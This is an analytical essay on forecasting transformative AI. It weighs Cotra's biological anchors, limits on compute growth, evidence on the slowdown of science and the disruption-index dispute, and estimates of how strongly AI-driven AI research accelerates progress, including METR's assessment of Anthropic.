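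The size of the gain from the first reasoning models favours Alexander. It was roughly tenfold, which is one of the twelve orders of magnitude, or about a year's growth at the measured rate. But Yudkowsky was right that AI could arrive before 2050 in more than one way. A forecast based on a single route will tend to give too late a date if there are others.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's long report mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Alexander answers that any forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI seems likely to arrive before this one fails. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition. The model has six anchors and dozens of inputs, but its results turned out to depend mainly on that forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI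 safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using a fixed rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. A range would have shown how much the predicted date depended on that rate, and would have given early dates more probability.

Neither of these exchanges settles how much compute is enough. The LessWrong critic argued that Cotra had never established this and that averaging the anchors could not make up for it. Averaging helps when several rough methods estimate the same quantity and err in different directions, but not when the methods have nothing to do with that quantity. The critic doubted that the computation of ancient nematodes has any bearing on how to train an AI. Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, so using only the brain-sized network gives almost the same date. That shows the extreme anchors did little harm,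 but not that the central one is right.

Alexander also says the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. This is an impression, and nobody can check how much compute transformative AI requires until it exists. Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been tested so far. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it is now around 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times that anchor, and AI has not transformed the economy.

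Mistakes about the requirement matter less when growth is fast, though. Each extra factor of ten adds two and a half years to the forecast if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but just under one year if it grows 10.7-fold. Even the evolution anchor, which is at least a million times higher than the medium-horizon estimate, would be within reach in 2037. This makes the method more useful for setting limits than for naming a year. Karnofsky defended it on those grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. A sceptic can reject the limit by arguing that no amount of scaling would be enough, or that compute can't keep growing at this pace.

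### If compute growth slows

Compute can't keep growing at this pace for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, and its compute spending is rising 4-fold a year. At that rate, its spending would grow from $40 billion a year to more than $300 billion, about 1% of American GDP, in a year and a half, and would exceed all of American GDP in less than five years. Epoch AI also found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year, so a company that grows faster than this is taking a larger share of the total, which it can't do indefinitely.

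Physical limits point to a similar date. Crox estimated that energy would limit the largest feasible training run to about 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and the supply of training data to about 10³⁰, and communication between chips to about 10³¹. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from the 2 or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4 in 2023, it will reach the energy limit in 2029 and the limit on chips and data in 2031. These are estimates of when growth becomes difficult. Developers could still build more power stations and chip factories after that, but more slowly.

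A slowdown in compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test ideas by training models. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how large this effect could be. They treat a model's time horizon as a function of effective compute, and assume that algorithms improve through experiments, whose number depends on compute. As algorithms get better, further improvements get harder to find, so it takes steady growth in experiments to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If growth in compute halves, growth in experiments halves, and so in the long run does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In short,

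new growth in horizon = old growth in horizon × (new growth in compute ÷ old growth in compute),

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

To check part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained every size in much the same way. In both families, the horizon grew about 2.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, over a range of four orders of magnitude, though the gains tapered off somewhat in the largest models. They present this only as supporting evidence.

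Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The delays grow when the tapering in the largest models is included, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

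The forecast starts from a trend that is already out of date, in which horizons double every seven months. METR has since measured faster growth. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a work-month in spring 2028, before the slowdown has much effect. The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the theory that horizons grow in proportion to compute. If that were so, the fall in doubling time from seven months to about four should have come with a similar jump in the growth of compute. Anthropic's 4-fold and OpenAI's 3-fold growth in spending show no such jump, because spending had already been growing at a similar rate for years. Reasoning training is a more likely cause, and the formula cannot represent a new technique of that sort.

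The table applies both possibilities to Cotra's anchors. It assumes that effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year. In the last two columns, growth in physical compute slows in 2030 to an invented rate of 1.5-fold a year.

| Compute required | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon) | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
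| 10³⁷ FLOP (long horizon) | 2034 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | 2037 | 2042 | 2054 |

If the medium-horizon anchor is about right, a slowdown in compute growth in 2030 would come too late to matter much. It would matter far more if the true requirement is hundreds of times higher, because most of the remaining scaling would then happen during the slowdown. A sceptic who expects compute to run short therefore also needs a reason to think the requirement is high.

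The gap between the last two columns depends on whether experiments or researchers limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume experiments do. When they added human researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. But they assumed the research staff would keep growing at its recent rate of 1.6-fold a year. They say their forecast holds only until AI systems can do enough of the research to speed it up without more compute.

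## Whether the slowdown of science counts against transformative AI

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms become harder to improve as they get better. Economists have found a similar pattern in many areas of research. In Argument C, a general slowdown of science is a reason to think transformative AI is unlikely soon. Researchers have looked for this slowdown in economic data, citations and Nobel prizes, but their results vary widely in quality.

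### The rising cost of progress

The economic evidence is the strongest. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

output growth = research productivity × research effort.

Research productivity is output growth (the percentage by which a technology improves in a year) divided by research effort (roughly the number of researchers working on it). An "idea" in this framework is whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth.

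Computer chips are the main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a growth rate of about 35% a year. But each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure kept in the version published in 2020. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. Among individual firms, the average decline was around 10% a year, and productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample.

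One objection is that research as a whole need not become less productive, because new technologies replace those that stop yielding gains. Bloom and colleagues tested this on the American economy. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital can't explain) had fallen by less than half. Research productivity had therefore fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year, halving every 13 or 14 years. The measure of effort is rough, since it includes spending on books, music and films, but correcting it would hardly remove a decline this large.

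As the blog Nintil points out, these results concern how much research effort progress takes more than how fast it happens. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years even as better chips became harder to invent. Someone who noticed falling research productivity in the 1970s and predicted an early end to the doubling would have been wrong for decades.

### What the disruption index measures

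A more famous claim is that scientists now make fewer discoveries that overturn earlier work. In a 2023 Nature study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded that both had become much less "disruptive". The Economist reports that the finding came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

The study scored each paper by how later papers cited it. Suppose a paper P has two references, A and B. Over the next five years, ten papers cite at least one of the three:

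- five cite P but neither A nor B
- two cite P together with A or B
- three cite A or B but not P

If F, B and R stand for these three counts, the formula for the CD index, as given by Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

P scores (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. The score would be 1 if every later paper cited P but not its references, as though P had made them obsolete, and −1 if every later paper cited P along with its references, which would suggest that P had consolidated existing work.

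A paper can be important without displacing earlier work. Funk told a columnist, in an article the Taipei Times carried, that the detection of gravitational waves announced in 2016 was not disruptive by this definition. The New World's *Critical Mass* notes that the 2021 paper on predicting protein structures with AI also scores low, although the work won a Nobel prize. A new AI method could transform the economy and still get a low score if researchers kept citing the work it built on.

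High scores are just as hard to interpret. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) re-examined the data behind an article in Science that linked disruption to younger researchers. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they suggest is that researchers in these countries replace internationally known references with local ones. They also note that a paper can score 0.33 based on only three later papers.

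### The dispute over the data

Holst and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that missing reference lists can inflate the score. If a database has lost P's list, the two papers that cited P together with A or B count as citing P alone, and the three that cited only A or B drop out of the calculation. P's score rises from 0.3 to 7/7, the maximum.

The data for the 2023 study contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from one of the charts. Most top-scoring entries in the public databases had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

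This error creates an apparent decline if older records lack references more often than newer ones. Suppose that records without references score 1 and all others score 0.03. If 10% of records from 1950 lack references but only 2% of those from 2010 do (both percentages are invented), the average score falls from 0.127 to 0.049 without any change in science. When Holst and colleagues removed every entry with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

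Longer reference lists also lower the scores. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As lists grow, more papers cite A or B for reasons unrelated to P. If ten more do so, P's score falls from 0.3 to 3/20, or 0.15. After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, but they considered the change too small to matter.

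The original researchers, Park, Leahey and Funk, defend their result in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They used the critics' preferred database, left out all papers without references, and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness had fallen by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, whose lack of references is not a data error. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

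That last point answers the claim about missing references well. It doesn't explain why the decline in the Web of Science data almost vanished when Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1, although this also removed any papers that deserved that score.

Nature published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026. The critique's title was by then milder, saying that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though he added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, the decline that remains under the critics' own model is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. The two sides still disagree about whether the critics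 reconstructed the Web of Science analysis correctly.

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe a small decline. Petersen and colleagues show that scores cluster tightly around zero, so a slight fall in a paper's score can drop it below a large share of other papers. With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny trend is statistically significant. Some decline probably remains after the corrections, but the steep fall that made the study famous is not reliable evidence about science.

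*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, and many of the studies apply similar indices to overlapping databases, so the list is much weaker evidence than 105 independent confirmations would be. It even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, because their regressions show a downward trend. Studies that don't rely on citation data are more informative. Bowen and colleagues analysed the wording of American patents and found that the patents' disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

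### Nobel-winning discoveries

Another approach is to ask scientists which discoveries matter most. For *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, Collison and Nielsen (2018) had scientists choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field, and these choices gave each decade a score (Clancy, *Science is getting harder*). Physicists rated the 1910s to 1930s highest, the years of the quantum revolution. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the 20th century scored higher than the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

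The survey shows a decline only in physics. Clancy argues that the flat trend in the other fields is itself a bad sign, because the number of scientists grew enormously between 1950 and 1980, and the best discoveries from a larger pool should be better. This argument again supports the claim that progress takes more effort, but it doesn't show that there is less progress. The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s, before the deep-learning era, because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel by 2018.

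Clancy also looked at how old the prize-winning work was. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than twenty years old. By 2015 the figure was close to 50%. Perhaps recent discoveries are less impressive, or the committee is working through a backlog before the discoverers die. Clancy doubts the second explanation, because the committee still rewards recent work it considers important enough. The gene-editing method CRISPR won in 2020, less than a decade after the main discoveries, and the protein-structure work won three years after its 2021 paper.

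Scientists may cite old papers to please senior colleagues, so Clancy checked patents, whose authors have less reason to do that. Among patents that cite research, the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015. This decline is modest, but it is hard to explain as deference to senior colleagues.

### Productivity and effort in AI

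The evidence that a given advance costs more than it used to is good, while the evidence that big discoveries have become rarer is weak. To apply this to AI, we need both halves of Bloom's identity. If effort doubles every five years and productivity halves every 13, yearly output changes by a factor of

2^(1/5 − 1/13) = 1.09,

so it rises by about 9% a year. Because output is itself a growth rate, a technology that improved by 35% one year would improve by about 38% the next.

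This table combines several growth rates for effort with the declines in productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. The figure for the seven biggest research funders comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?*, which reports that the funders' investment in research and development grew fourfold between 2000 and 2021. The AI figures are Davidson's estimate for the field and the growth rate Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI's research staff.

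| Research effort | Growth per year | Yearly output if productivity falls as in the US economy (5.1%) | As in chips (6.8%) | As in the average firm (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American research since the 1930s | 4.3% | −1% | −2% | −6% |
| Seven biggest funders, 2000–2021 | 6.8% | +2% | 0% | −3% |
| AI research, Davidson's estimate | 11% | +5% | +4% | 0% |
| Doubling every five years | 15% | +9% | +7% | +4% |
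| OpenAI's research staff | 60% | +52% | +49% | +45% |

AI's inputs are growing so fast that a typical decline in research productivity would not slow the field down. The last row overstates the effect, since a company can hire researchers from its competitors without adding to the field's total. But staff are only part of AI's research effort, and spending on compute has grown even faster, by a factor of four each year at Anthropic.

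However, the table treats effort and productivity as independent, which they may not be. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because effort rose so fast, with more researchers using up the available ideas sooner. If AI works the same way, its productivity would fall as rapidly as effort grows, and yearly output would stay flat.

Flat research output still means that a technology improves exponentially, as chips did, but only while research effort keeps growing. Suppose METR's time horizon doubles every four months while effort grows at its present rate, and effort stops growing when the horizon reaches 16 hours. If effort means research staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, each of the three doublings in a year needs about 17% more effort than the one before. Once effort is fixed, each doubling therefore takes about 17% longer than the last, and the seven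 doublings from 16 hours to a work-year take almost four years instead of 28 months. If effort means spending on compute, growing 4-fold a year, each doubling takes about 59% longer than the last, and the same seven take about 14 years.

A complete freeze is unlikely. But if someone expects AI's inputs to stop growing soon and thinks compute is the most important one, the calculation shows that Argument C gives them good reason to expect a long wait for transformative AI.

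Direct evidence on disruption in AI is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' study of 646,100 AI papers, in which average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose sharply as deep learning spread. But Cao and Cai found that disruptiveness declined noticeably over two decades in nearly every category of AI patent, and Jurowetzki and colleagues found that AI researchers produce less disruptive work after moving from universities to companies. All three results are subject to the index's problems. At most, they suggest that a field can depart from the general trend when a new method takes over.

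### How much a general slowdown should change a forecast

Argument C also assumes that transformative AI is a radical technology and that radical advances have become scarce. The second assumption treats a fall in the share of papers that are disruptive as a fall in their number. Li and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. AI needs a few important advances, and publishing many minor papers alongside them doesn't make those advances less likely, unless researchers fail to notice them.

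Narayanan and Kapoor think this last possibility is serious. Scientists can read only so many papers, so in a crowded field they fall back on familiar ones and overlook unusual work. AI researchers publish a great deal. But a company that tries a new training method can see within weeks or months whether it improves a model, which makes a good idea easier to recognise than in fields where the only test is other researchers' opinions.

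A general slowdown should still lower the starting probability for any ambitious technology. A forecaster who uses Davidson's method might think that modern research projects are only half as likely to succeed as the historical ones in its reference classes. Cutting the first-trial chance from 1/300 to 1/600 lowers the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 from 2.6% to 1.5%. This is a large proportional drop, but the forecast ignores everything AI systems have done so far.

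The slowdown should matter much less to someone who forecasts from AI's own record. If ideas in AI have become harder to find, the trends in benchmarks and effective compute already reflect this, so lowering the forecast to account for it would count it twice. The average across science is a reasonable guess for a field nobody has measured, but AI has years of measurements, and an average is weak evidence about an unusual field. In Bloom and colleagues' sample, for example, research productivity did not fall at up to 15% of firms.

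The slowdown is a bigger problem for what happens after AGI. Transformative AI has to change the whole economy, and much of that change would depend on progress in fields where research has become expensive. American research effort rose 23-fold without speeding up productivity growth, so a large increase in research, whether by people or machines, would not guarantee a tenfold acceleration in growth. Narayanan and Kapoor compare adding more research to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also warn that careless use of AI could worsen the slowdown, since machine-learning errors have affected more than 600 papers across 30 scientific fields.

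The slowdown of science is a much stronger objection to forecasts in which AI transforms the world by inventing new technologies than to those in which it does so by doing existing jobs. Under Karnofsky's longer definition, AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers would be transformative even if it never made a scientific discovery.

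## How AI research done by AI changes the estimate

The argument from slow progress assumes that AI will keep advancing at about its past pace. That is reasonable only while the inputs to research keep growing much as they did before. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in AI research. AI systems now write much of the code and run some of the experiments, so better AI adds research effort, which in turn produces better AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI could improve faster and faster even if companies stopped hiring researchers and buying chips.

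Many people call the loop "recursive self-improvement". As METR (2026) points out, some mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's, while others mean only super-exponential growth, or AI that improves itself without people. People can therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether it has begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

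### When the loop sustains itself

In most fields, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress takes growing effort. AI research has an extra route. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links:

loop strength = return to research × effort gained from ability × ability gained from algorithms.

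Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the long-run percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

If the loop strength is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, each gain still leads to another, but a smaller one. With a strength of 0.5, a gain of one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. For any strength below 1, an initial gain of one unit leads to a total of 1/(1 − strength) units.

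A loop that can't sustain itself can therefore still make progress much faster. In the long run of this model, if staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop strength of 0.5 doubles the pace of AI progress, 0.75 quadruples it and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. If staff and compute stop growing, progress fades. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point, that progress per year can speed up even while each improvement takes more work.

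Fully automating AI research does not guarantee an "intelligence explosion" either. The mathematician I. J. Good used that term in 1965, when he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set one off by designing better machines. Cunningham and colleagues argue in response that research can slow down even when machines do all of it, if new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate or some other input runs short.

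### Estimates of its strength

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of 1. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's index by about 15 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra index point would have to add 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

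The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made programmers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because it relies on self-reports.

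The next table varies two of the economists' inputs. The last column uses Epoch AI's newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including gains from later stages of training. The economists list this estimate but leave it out of their calculation. The last row assumes that staff account for a third of research costs, a rough estimate the economists also cite, and that AI makes staff, but not compute, more productive.

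| Gain in research effort over 16 index points | Per point | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold for staff only | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one combination passes the threshold, and it depends on the staff's estimate being accurate and on research effort still only tripling each year. The second assumption is probably out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, the return on it is lower.

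Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The bottom left figure in the table, 0.19, is based on pessimistic but reasonable inputs and would have to rise about fivefold, which matches the low end of his range. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running many agents in parallel gets work done sooner but does much less to help them solve harder problems. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

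None of these estimates rules out a stronger feedback loop later. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the effort gained per point is probably rising. In their note for METR, two of the group describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft.

### What the companies report

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. This measures how much the researchers use agents, not what they gain from them. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards its target of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

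Anthropic has tested Claude's judgment as well as its output. *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of Anthropic's human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Choosing well between possible next steps is a research skill, but a good choice can stay entirely within an established approach.

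The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as coding has sped up at Anthropic, code review has become the bottleneck because people still do it. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an AI that writes it instantly only halves the total.

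The best outside evidence so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. A small team worked with internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

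If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4. This estimate is rough because the formula describes the long run, but the pace can clearly double even if the loop can't sustain itself.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. It also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That may be why Naam, writing in September, saw no acceleration.

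Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's more formal surveys have had problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of the company's February risk report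 and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. If the staff were 12 times as productive while the models improved only twice as fast, something else would have to be holding the research back.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, also updated its dates in response, as Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes.

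### Whether AI can find the next paradigm

According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sceptics who accept a doubled pace can therefore still defend Argument A. If AI needs a new paradigm before it can invent new paradigms, today's AI can't invent the one it needs. It might make engineering five times as fast, but humans would still have to find the crucial idea at their usual speed.

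Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a version of this chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain. However much AI improves that process, the gain never reaches 2-fold. The economists call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with running a model more efficiently, and less with new architectures, such as the transformer was, where checking takes more.

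The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some support to this view. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and asked them to improve on the record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions. METR very roughly estimated that human work cost $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have increased speed by about 4%. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) say in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that many researchers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

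One reply to the chicken-and-egg argument is that new paradigms often combine existing ideas. Even belief propagation, Judea Pearl's 1982 method for calculating probabilities in a network, was much the same as a method Robert Gallager had published in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data. David MacKay and Radford Neal pointed out the connection in 1996. Anyone could have worked out Pearl's method by hand decades earlier, so a lack of computers or engineers did not hold it back. In the 1960s, an AI that had read everything could have told a researcher with a probability problem about Gallager's paper. The researcher would still have had to see how to generalise the method, because Gallager had applied it only to error correction. The transformer also combined existing ideas, so AI might help to find a new paradigm without a rare gift for originality.

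Progress on narrow tasks might also lead to a broader advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates itself while in use. Learning in this way is close to the ability language models most plausibly lack.

Alvin Djajadikerta, who is more pessimistic about science in general, argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that AI trained to predict existing data inherits the concepts behind it. In 1849 the physician William Farr found that Londoners who lived on higher ground were less likely to die of cholera, and blamed bad air in low-lying areas. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it would not have discovered microbes in the water, because nobody had recorded them.

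Djajadikerta's modern examples are similar. Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately without forming any representation of gravity. Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials, but most of them swapped elements within known crystal structures. Both are skilled uses of an existing framework. Djajadikerta also cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more but together covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, as Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about crowded fields would suggest.

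These examples bear less directly on AI research, where agents can run new experiments instead of relying on fixed records. Djajadikerta's main argument is that scientists have no quick way to tell which new paradigm is best. Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, and Einstein's, which did without it, initially explained the known data about equally well. An AI that rates ideas by how well they fit accepted science would probably have preferred Lorentz's. In AI research, by contrast, developers can measure whether a new design reduces a model's error. A clear score also lets a program find original solutions. Djajadikerta's own example is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing millions of games and found moves no expert would have considered.

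But a score identifies a good idea only if the test is large enough. The transformer's advantage was modest in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, so an agent running thousands of experiments that size could easily overlook a similar invention. Testing every candidate at full scale would take far more compute than human or AI researchers have. Cunningham and colleagues add that if an algorithm helps only in large training runs, inventing it early brings little benefit until the compute is available.

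AI's results come closest to original discovery in mathematics. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks a similar jump will soon happen in AI research. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution of one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But even a correct proof of a famous conjecture can come from applying known methods persistently, which is roughly what Patel says AI is good at. Such a proof would amount to a new approach if mathematicians went on to use its concepts elsewhere, and that usually takes years to find out. So far, no AI system has clearly originated a paradigm shift.

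### How much sooner

AI can shorten the wait for AGI even if it doesn't invent the next paradigm, because it can speed up the development that follows. Under Lindy's law, if AGI needs one more shift as large as the transformer and then seven years of development, it has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years. The table shows how this estimate changes if AI doubles the speed of the search for the new paradigm, the speed of development, or both.

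| Chance of AGI within ten years | Search at the old pace | Search twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Development takes 7 years | 25% | 40% |
| Development takes 3.5 years | 42% | 59% |

Speeding up only development raises the estimate about as much as speeding up only the search for new paradigms. So even if AI can't find new paradigms, the estimate should rise as long as AI can speed up the engineering that follows their discovery. These figures assume that the doubling starts now and lasts, and that development doesn't have to wait for new chips or data centres.

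Things are different if the missing abilities need several separate breakthroughs. Suppose AGI needs three shifts and, for simplicity, no development time. Doubling the speed of the search raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 15% to 33%, but if AI can't help with the search, the chance stays at 15%. The chicken-and-egg argument therefore matters most to people who think several ideas are missing.

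The argument from slow progress could also still partly hold if AI does AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that affect the economy, and consider a self-sustaining acceleration more likely in the narrow ones. METR's evidence from Anthropic also comes mostly from tasks that are easy to check. In the earlier example, AI gained five percentage points a year on abilities that tests don't cover and needed eighteen years to finish. If AI research done by AI doubled the pace on both tested and untested abilities, the wait would fall to nine years, but it would stay at eighteen if only the tested abilities sped up.

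## Historical analogies and how far they carry

People who distrust models of AI progress often argue from the history of other technologies instead. Sceptics of near-term transformative AI cite nuclear fusion, which has improved for decades without producing a commercial power plant, while their opponents cite the experts who dismissed powered flight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

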